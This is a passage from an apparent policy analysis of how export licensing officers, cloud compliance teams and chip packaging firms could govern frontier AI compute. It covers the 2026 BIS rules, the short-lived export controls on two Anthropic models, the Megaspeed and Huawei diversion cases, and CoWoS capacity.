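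Suppose, for illustration, that the rule produces 1,000 more applications a year. That would be only about 3% of the total, but they would all go to the few officers who understand AI chips. BIS could ease the strain by granting exemptions, but it would lose leverage. It had already moved in that direction in 2026, when a change in the United Arab Emirates' status gave the Emirati company G42 access to advanced chips without a licence, as Warren complains in her letter.

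### Export controls on two models

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. By June 13 the Commerce Department had blocked foreign access to both. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

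These export controls affected an American frontier developer more directly than any others in 2026. They applied to the model itself and came within days of its release. Anthropic had no workaround, because no other supplier could sell its models abroad on its behalf. The controls lasted less than three weeks.

It is uncertain whether the controls had anything to do with severe risk. If Chow's account is right, the department acted because a powerful model's safeguards had failed, which is close to what someone worried about severe risk would want a licensing office to do. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained the controls, and connects them to an earlier dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On that reading, officials may have used a safety power against a company they were already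 in a dispute with. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot judge whether the pause did any good. Anthropic may have repaired the safeguards during those weeks, or the department may simply have changed its mind.

Five months later, the November rule abolished the export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Diffusion Rule had created this classification so that BIS could require licences for sending certain weights abroad. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the June control on models probably rested on some other authority, possibly BIS's power to notify a single company that it needs a licence.

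The repeal removed a published rule that developers could have read in advance, but the government seems to have kept the power to stop a model at the border suddenly and without giving reasons. That power may be useful in an emergency, but it is a poor way to make developers more careful, because a company that doesn't know why its model was a problem can't prepare the next one any better.

### Would more officers make AI safer?

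Exporters and security analysts both want a more capable BIS, for different reasons.

The exporters' case is strongest for ordinary goods. In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms had lost business because of delays, and 88% said that foreign competitors made comparable products. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid 2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of firms said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take their delayed orders. In those cases, an American company loses a sale and the delay hurts the Chinese buyer very little. The firms have an interest in how their losses are seen, but their reasoning is sound wherever a substitute does exist. It applies less well to the leading AI chips. American companies asked to send 3.4 million of them to China, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

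Security analysts worry about what BIS lets through. Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite objections from cabinet officials and US intelligence agencies, according to *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, and must update it constantly because firms evade it through shell companies. BIS added 465 entries in 2023. Warren wrote in late July 2026 that it had added none since October 2025, although one of her questions to the agency mentions four additions in 2026. The department also moved some BIS enforcement agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, according to *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (International Business Times, 2026). The department confirmed temporary assignments and cited credible threats.

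Warren accuses BIS of being both too slow and too lax. Both can be true, because an agency can keep a maker of laboratory equipment waiting months for a licence while approving a large order of AI chips with little scrutiny.

Hiring more licensing officers would mainly speed up sales of ordinary goods, which is worth doing but has little to do with severe risk. Suppose that a 210-day wait for an export to China consists of 60 days of officers' work and 150 days on a senior official's desk. This split is invented, but it fits what exporters described. Doubling the number of officers might cut their part to 30 days, but the application would still take 180. A routine application that no senior official held up would fall from 60 days to 30. Where faster processing did reach AI chips, it would speed up whatever sales the leadership had already decided to allow.

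Expertise could help more. An officer who understands large training runs could tell whether an order was big enough to train a frontier model, or whether a buyer's plan for screening its customers would work. But this would matter only if the officer's superiors wanted to know. Intelligence agencies already employ experts, and Commerce went ahead over their objections. More enforcement agents would also help, since licence conditions have little effect if nobody checks them. But the agents would need leaders willing to act on what they found.

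Changing the licence conditions would be more promising. The January policy already makes licences conditional on buyers screening remote users after the sale. BIS could similarly require buyers of very large numbers of chips to test their models for help with weapons before releasing them. It already cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as reasons for its rules, so it could probably do this without a new law. Checking compliance inside China would be very hard, and buyers that disliked the terms might turn to Chinese chips. The condition also wouldn't apply to American developers.

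Anyone proposing such a condition would do better to approach the people who write the policy than the officers who apply it. That is becoming harder for outsiders. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that BIS has been engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. A bipartisan Senate bill would create technical advisory committees for the agency (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Someone who understands severe risk could inform the agency by getting a seat on one, but exporters will want the seats too. A more immediate opportunity is the November rule, on which BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Any serious comment should also go to the Treasury and the National Security Council, since they wrote the rule.

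## Rules and diversion cases: compliance teams at cloud companies

An export licence applies to a chip once, when it crosses a border. After that, a cloud company that owns the chip can rent it to a new customer every week and cut a customer off within minutes. Compliance staff at cloud companies therefore have leverage that licensing officers lack.

Until recently, US export law gave compliance teams at cloud companies little reason to focus on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't get a licence for an advanced AI chip could rent one in another country. BIS restricted this in November 2026.

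### What a compliance team sees

To run its business, a cloud provider has to know whom it bills, how the customer pays, which data centre runs the customer's work, and how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also see the network addresses the customer connects from, and it can ask for documents naming the customer's owners, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

A cloud provider usually doesn't see what its customers do with the chips they rent. The code, the training data and the finished model belong to the customer, and business customers expect the provider not to inspect them. A compliance officer may know that a Singapore firm has rented 5,000 chips for three months without knowing whether it is training a model to write advertisements or to design proteins.

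Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider doesn't need to look inside a job to learn about it, because information the provider mostly has already can indicate how much computing the job has used and whether it is training a model or running a finished one. This information doesn't show what the model can do.

Often no single company has even this much information. In January 2025 guidance, BIS recognised that one party may own a data centre, another may guard it, and others may own the chips, manage the chips' digital security or use the computing. The building's owner sees the racks and power bills, while a reseller may be the only company that has met the customer.

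### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its owners. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not cover American customers, who include most frontier developers.

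The two duties rested on separate executive orders. President Trump signed the order behind the identity checks in January 2021. President Biden signed the order behind the training reports in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

The identity checks could have gone ahead anyway, but apparently didn't. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. The bill would add little if a compulsory scheme were in force.

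### The remote-access control

The control that BIS introduced on November 19, 2026 takes a different approach. It requires a licence for the chips, and the need for a licence depends on who will use them remotely. Morrison Foerster and BIS set out the parts, which work as follows:

1. **Knowledge.** Anyone who exports covered chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will serve a restricted customer in large volume. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.
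2. **Ultimate parent.** A restricted customer is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts. So does indirect access, for example through a reseller.
3. **Volume.** The control applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The aggregate is the sum over all the chips.
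4. **Linked data centres.** Sites count together if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
5. **Later changes.** If a data centre takes on a restricted customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.
6. **Existing services.** Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing access to future exports.

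BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if they meet reporting and due-diligence conditions.

The knowledge standard weakens the incentive not to ask that Zittrain's defamation cases illustrated, because a cloud company that deliberately avoids asking who owns its customer may have "knowledge" anyway. The rule also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries.

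Under BIS's January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026), Chinese buyers of chips like the H200 already had a similar job. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, runs a large cloud business, so an American restriction would have depended partly on Alibaba's compliance staff.

The new control seems to miss data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in Virginia involves no export, re-export or foreign transfer. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act were worried about this kind of rental. The senators who wrote to the Commerce Department on November 12 may have shared that worry. They wrote about gaps in the controls, including US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

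### How many chips the threshold allows

To convert the threshold into chips, divide 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip.

Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The H200 has more memory but the same speed, so the threshold is also roughly 760 H200s. The later B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, and 333 of them reach the threshold. The published speeds of Rubin, the generation Nvidia announced for 2026, imply a TPP of at least 140,000, so fewer than 90 would be enough.

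The permitted computing power stays the same as chips improve, so the permitted number of chips falls. That computing power is small by frontier standards. A customer running 760 H100s at 40% of their full 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, would get about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier. Reaching that level in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

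So the control should cover any restricted customer that rents enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, and many that rent far less. A customer could stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several unlinked sites. But training one model across them would be slow and awkward, and if the customer connected the sites itself, they might count as "linked".

The threshold looks strict next to BIS's other decisions. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. If those were all H200s, each approval covered about 100 times as much computing power as the company may now rent from an overseas data centre without anyone needing a licence.

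### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. The known facts are fewer than the publicity about the case suggests.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company's site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

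Alice Huang had been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairwoman and one of its key controllers, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

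The other claims about Megaspeed are allegations. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Several news organisations have reported suspicions that she spied for China. Reuters couldn't verify these suspicions, and the Chinese government rejects them. Megaspeed says that Huang left in August 2025 and that its business is lawful. House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the investigation or transferred it to the Justice Department, but the joint statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

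The allegations also concern two different acts. Shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence was already illegal. Under the view BIS took in 2009 and 2014, renting a Chinese company a chip located in Malaysia or Singapore was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legality of such past arrangements "contestable". If Megaspeed only rented out its chips, it may have broken no US export rule at the time.

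Ordinary checks could have found some of this. A supplier that asked Megaspeed who controlled it might have received the same inaccurate answer as the police, but it could have compared that answer with company records, the signatures on contracts and the source of the money. It could also have visited the data centres to count the servers. Nvidia could have looked for conflicts of interest among its own staff. Routine declarations would let it reassign decisions about a customer when the person responsible has a personal connection to that customer.

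The dates suggest that an official request can get a supplier to act sooner than it would on its own. The request for records came 4 to 17 months after the investigation began, but Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about two months of the request. Nvidia may have been conducting its own review, so this evidence is only suggestive.

None of these checks would have shown what anyone was training on the chips.

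### Smuggling through Texas and renting in Indonesia

Other cases are better documented. By November 2026, the Department of Justice had charged 17 defendants with smuggling semiconductors allegedly worth billions of dollars in total. The charges came from six investigations under the second Trump administration.

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China. A seller or bank that checked where the payments came from would have had good reason to ask questions.

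A case from Indonesia involved renting and was apparently lawful. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200's generation, for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the new threshold. Indosat would now need a licence to keep providing that much computing to INF Tech. A compliance team wouldn't have needed to detect anything, because the parties knew who the customer was, but they had no rule against the deal.

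### Reporting very large training runs

Export controls distinguish customers by nationality. Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for cloud companies that would also cover domestic customers. In this role, the companies would secure AI systems against theft, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against those that break them.

Record keeping is the most modest of these. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time to find the most computing a customer could have done. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 8 × 10^25 operations, assuming full speed with 8-bit numbers. It cannot have reached 10^26 on those chips alone, so the provider would have nothing to report. A customer with 32,500 H100s could have reached it, so the provider would notify the government, which could then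 ask the customer what it was doing.

The calculation gives only an upper limit. The customer with 32,500 chips might be running a popular chatbot rather than training a model. Another customer might split a training run between two providers so that each sees half, or bring in a model it had partly trained elsewhere. Heim and colleagues think that providers could often tell training from other work by its technical pattern, which would reduce false alarms. Split runs are harder to detect unless all providers report to one office.

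SB 53 already requires reports from developers. A second report, from the cloud company, would make it harder for a developer to conceal a training run, because the developer would have to conceal it from the cloud company too.

Governments have moved away from the idea since 2024. In September 2024, in addition to its proposal on foreign customers, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned to train models above 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. It had not finalised that rule when the administration changed. Also in September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on cluster operators. The Cloud Security Act would make reporting voluntary and limit it to suspected misuse, which would rarely include a large training run by a well-known American developer.

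### Objections to using cloud companies as gatekeepers

Customers might reasonably object that they rent computing on the understanding that nobody will inspect their work. A report on a training run could also reveal a start-up's plans to officials, and possibly to its competitors if it leaked. These objections can be answered fairly well if the rule requires only simple record keeping, because the report would need only a name, a number of chips and a period of time, and a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Hospitals and universities would almost never reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. The objections become stronger if the government wants the provider to judge whether a model is dangerous, since that would require looking at the model or its training data.

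Another worry is that customers would move to foreign providers. In April 2025, the US chip industry's trade association argued that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS has since repealed, risked undermining American leadership (SIA, 2025). The November control avoids part of this problem because it applies to the chips regardless of who operates them. A Malaysian cloud company with Nvidia chips has to comply just as an American one operating in Malaysia does, and putting the chips in foreign-made servers doesn't exempt them. BIS has also said that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

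The remaining gaps are chips that the United States doesn't control and places where nobody checks. Singapore's ministries said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), but they were also consulting companies about the rule's effect on business. A reporting duty that covered only American cloud companies would not reach as far as that rule. For the biggest American developers, though, building their own data centres is a more obvious workaround than moving abroad, because no outside provider would be there to report anything.

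The conflict of interest is a harder objection to answer. Google sells cloud computing, trains its own frontier models and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A compliance officer at one of these companies may have to check a customer whose success is worth billions of dollars to the employer. The officer may also handle information about a rival's training run that the employer's own researchers would want to see.

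Fixed duties reduce both dangers. If a law requires a report whenever a customer's computing passes a stated level, the officer has less room to favour a partner or harass a rival, and an auditor can compare the reports with the bills. The law could also forbid the company from sharing the information with its model developers. Fixed duties do not help when Google trains a model on its own chips, because Google is then both supplier and developer. The duty to report would have to fall on Google as an owner of computing, and the government would again be relying on a developer to report on itself.

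### Sanctions, fraud and severe risk

To follow the November rule, a compliance officer has to ask where a customer's ultimate parent is based, who controls it and how much computing it wants, but not whether anyone has tested whether the customer's model can help with biological weapons, or how the customer would stop an agent that misbehaved. An American customer can rent a hundred times the threshold without raising any issue under the rule.

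These questions stem from the concern BIS expressed about weapons and cyberattacks, but compliance officers end up asking who owns the customer. That may be sensible, since they can check ownership, but it misses dangers from customers with acceptable owners.

Legal advice to the industry has a similar emphasis. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), written for developers and operators of US data centres, warns that foreign adversaries may target these facilities for their sensitive data, controlled chips and vulnerable control systems. This warning is about attacks on data centres, but a loss of control could start with a paying customer's own model.

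Cloud companies also have commercial reasons to look for fraud, because someone who rents thousands of chips with a stolen card leaves a large unpaid bill. Some employ people who work on severe risk. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have published frontier safety frameworks, but these apply to the companies' own models, not to models that their cloud customers train.

On this evidence, cloud compliance teams attend mainly to sanctions, export controls and fraud. Little public information exists about what individual officers ask, and some may go further than the rules require. But an officer who became worried about an American developer's model would have no rule on severe risks to apply and no designated office to tell. Briefing officers would do little to fix this. A legal duty to report large training runs would do more, and officers could comply without becoming experts in AI safety.

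American companies that use the exemption for the five restricted countries must already file monthly reports, as Stan notes. As a modest start, BIS could try adding a line to those reports for any customer that has rented enough computing to reach 10^26 operations. This would cover only those countries, and BIS might need new authority to ask for the information, as well as staff to review it.

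## Production data: chip packaging firms

Every accelerator that a licensing officer approves or a cloud company rents out first goes through a packaging firm. Few firms can do this work at scale, and through most of 2026 they couldn't meet demand. They have real power over which chip designers wait, but they would find it hard to use that power against a particular AI developer. US export rules also give them a narrower legal role, which BIS created in January 2025 and cut back in November 2026.

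### Why processor and memory share a base

An AI processor calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Designers therefore put several stacks of thin memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor. In Nvidia's H100, 5,120 data lines connect the processor to five stacks and carry about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Unlike an ordinary circuit board, a slice of silicon has room for that many wires along the edge of a chip, because a factory can print wires about a thousandth of a millimetre wide on it.

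TSMC's process for this is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", and the name follows the order of the work:

1. TSMC prints the wiring on a silicon wafer, which will be the shared base.
2. Machines bond the processors and memory stacks to the wafer through tiny bumps of solder.
3. TSMC seals the chips in resin and cuts the wafer into modules.
4. A machine mounts each module on a substrate, a larger board that connects it to the rest of the server, and the finished part goes through testing.

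Outside assembly firms, chiefly ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor, began with mounting and testing and have been taking on more of the earlier steps. The market research firm TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper that described them as a "TSMC-like" second supply chain.

Some designs avoid TSMC's wafer step. AMD puts a small silicon bridge on a standard substrate, and an outside firm can assemble this on existing lines, according to Borecraft's blog post *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck* (2026).

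### Capacity and who gets it

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figures are outsiders' estimates, in wafers per month. The research group Epoch AI relied on numbers from SemiWiki and TrendForce for 2023 to 2025. TrendForce (2026) relays a forecast for 2026 from institutional investors. The 2027 figure is only market talk, reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The 2028 figure is TSMC's plan, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AsiaAI.FYI newsletter item based on a Taiwanese news story.

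| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027 (market talk) | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

If the 2026 forecast is right, capacity grew about ninefold in three years. The same investors expected outside firms to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total to nearly 200,000. TSMC would have roughly 70% of that total and the outside firms the rest. ASE expected its advanced packaging revenue to double in 2026, according to the blog Live in the Future.

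Nvidia and Apple were still the dominant customers for TSMC's most advanced manufacturing and packaging in September 2026, according to supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Apple's share probably reflects phones and computers more than AI.

Wafer counts overstate the growth in accelerators, because accelerators are getting bigger. Live in the Future puts Nvidia's Rubin at 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and says a wafer may hold as few as four. That looks too low, since nine squares of that size would fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. But if the previous generation fitted 16 to a wafer and the new one fits nine, doubling the number of wafers would produce only an eighth more accelerators, though each would be more powerful.

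### Was packaging still the limit in late 2026?

CoWoS capacity was still one of the limits. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). Wei was responding to a point about competition from Intel and had good reason to stress the demand for TSMC's product, but Chen's sources also described a shortage two months later. Investors cited by TrendForce put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% in June and expected it to shrink to about 10% by the end of the year and to improve further in 2027.

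Other inputs were short as well. In September, capacity on TSMC's newest processes for making processors, 3nm and 2nm, was as tight as its packaging capacity. Borecraft reports that three Taiwanese substrate makers had sold out, with orders stretching into 2028 and 2029. That shortage also constrains AMD's alternative. Memory supply is harder to judge. Epoch AI uses estimates from the memory maker Micron that the high-bandwidth memory market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but dollar figures don't separate higher output from higher prices.

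A packaging firm's leverage depends on what else is scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designers want 100 accelerators, packaging firms can assemble 90, and memory makers can supply enough for 85. The industry will make 85. A packaging firm could withdraw capacity for five accelerators without reducing output, and a new packaging plant wouldn't increase it. Electricity is a later constraint because it limits how many accelerators a developer can switch on.

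The evidence suggests that packaging was becoming one shortage among several, though it doesn't show that memory or power had replaced it as the main one by late 2026. It also suggests that packaging firms' leverage over the whole industry will probably weaken in 2027 if the new lines open on time.

### Could a packaging firm make a developer wait?

TSMC already decides which chip designers must wait for capacity. Chen reports that in September the company was adjusting its allocation of advanced capacity as large customers changed their orders, and that Amazon's chip unit was getting more of the 3nm supply. Packaging firms can also raise prices. Outside firms were doing so in July, according to *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026), and TSMC was considering a 20% increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

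Using this power for safety would be much harder, mainly because packaging firms sell to chip designers and rarely to AI developers. A firm assembling an Nvidia accelerator can't tell whether it will train a frontier model or forecast the weather, and it could restrict one developer's supply only by restricting Nvidia's. A packaging firm could single out Google and Amazon, which design their own accelerators, but both also rent those chips to many ordinary customers.

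If ASE refused to package a designer's chips, the designer could try Amkor or TSMC. A refusal by TSMC would be far more serious, because TSMC usually makes the processor too. If TSMC withheld only the packaging, the designer could turn to Intel's competing technology or to an outside firm. Shortages have already pushed demand toward these alternatives (Chen 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). An outside firm with no spare line would need new equipment, which takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and then time to install it and prove that it works. The designer might also have to redesign the package. A year seems a reasonable guess for the whole workaround, or longer if substrates remained scarce.

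The packaging firm would have legal problems of its own well before then. Large customers commonly reserve capacity in advance, so a firm that turned one away because it feared the customer's AI could be sued for breach of contract and would have no law to cite in its defence.

Governments would probably step in too. Under the licensing policy that BIS adopted in January 2026, exporters of chips like the H200 to China must show that the order won't divert "global foundry capacity" from customers in the United States. The US government is therefore unlikely to tolerate a Taiwanese company putting American customers last. Taiwan's government would have reason to press TSMC to back down, since it depends on American support and had already faced a 32% US tariff on its exports in April 2025 (Reuters, via the South China Morning Post).

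A packaging firm is therefore very unlikely to refuse a frontier customer on its own initiative. TSMC could carry out a slowdown if the American and Taiwanese governments both wanted one, but the people to persuade would be officials in those governments.

### The dies that reached Huawei

Packaging firms got their legal role after a failure at TSMC. US sanctions had stopped TSMC from working for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Two unnamed people told Reuters, according to TechSpot, that Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which took them to TSMC. TSMC then made the dies, the single pieces of silicon that go into a package, apparently without knowing who they were for.

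The arrangement came to light in 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and concluded that TSMC had made the die inside. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said it complied with the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

By then Huawei had all of the more than two million dies TSMC had made, US officials told the research centre CSIS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That headline overstates the number of accelerators, at least for the later Ascend 910C, which uses two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million accelerators. TechInsights found TSMC's dies in several samples of the 910C in 2025, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei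 Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

In April 2025, Reuters' sources said that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation.

TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, so it had an unusual chance to notice that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Huawei chip and become suspicious. A foundry, the factory that makes the dies, may otherwise know little about them. BIS has pointed out that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Once the dies leave the foundry, someone else can package them into a product the foundry never sees.

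### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule. The Huawei case almost certainly prompted it. The rule's background section names neither Huawei nor TSMC, but it describes Chinese companies obtaining chips through shell companies and intermediaries, and says that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical". The United States blacklisted Sophgo, also in January 2025, according to Verdict.

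Before the rule, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A dishonest customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging firm combine them. BIS had also concluded that some chips below that threshold were powerful enough to need a licence.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging firm exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything finer, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip and get a licence. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

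1. **The designer.** BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and lets the foundry report its details to BIS.
2. **The foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
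3. **The packaging firm.** One of 24 approved packaging firms attests to the same thing.

The limit is looser for packages without high-bandwidth memory. It rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

The transistor count covers the whole package, so splitting a design across several dies no longer avoids the limit. Two dies of 25 billion transistors would each have fallen below the old warning threshold, but together they exceed the new limit. BIS chose transistor count because foundries and packaging firms can check it between themselves, whereas they often have to take the customer's word for a chip's performance. A packaging firm can estimate the count fairly well from a die's area. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, 30 billion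 transistors take up about 305 square millimetres.

If the rule had been in force earlier, TSMC would have had to presume that Sophgo's chip was restricted. TSMC could not have used the designer route because Sophgo is headquartered in China, so it would have needed a transistor count or a licence.

The rule has little effect on the American frontier developers' own chip supply. BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, and none of them needs a packaging firm's attestation.

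### What changed in November 2026

The attestation mattered mostly to smaller designers without approved status. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS narrowed its use in the November rule that also restricted remote access to chips. Attestations from foundries and packaging firms no longer count if the designer is located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or has its ultimate parent there. They also no longer count for designers in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries for which the rule newly requires chip licences. Unless such a designer is approved or authorised, the exporter needs a licence.

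The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia that has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make chips designed to stay below the transistor limit. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, including Samsung, and 이 reports worries that they will lose business.

The authorised route is also temporary. Designers originally had to apply for approval by April 13, 2026 or lose their authorised status, but BIS moved the deadline to December 31, 2026 in a Federal Register notice. A designer that applies keeps the status for only 180 days after its application, so BIS will have to decide these cases within that time or legitimate companies will need licences.

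These changes move power from packaging firms to BIS, which evidently doubted that a transistor count from a respectable firm was enough when the customer might be a front company. A packaging firm can still refuse to attest for a small designer elsewhere, which could delay that designer by months while it seeks a licence.

BIS justifies the January 2025 rule partly by the danger that frontier models could help design weapons of mass destruction, but the checks it requires concern diversion. The questionnaire for authorised designers covers whether the company is genuine, whether it or any other party to the deal is on a government blacklist, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. To approve a packaging firm, officials look at its ownership, its compliance record and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing resources. The industry has watched these requirements closely,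 and one part of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) consists of comments and questions on the foundry provisions. This is good evidence that chip companies attend to export compliance, but it reveals little about whether anyone at a packaging firm has thought about loss of control, which no rule requires them to consider.

### Security features and finished-chip counts

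Some people want accelerators to have built-in features that enforce rules, for example by proving a chip's location or preventing it from running without permission. Packaging firms would matter more if these features had to be added during packaging, but most of the features don't have to be.

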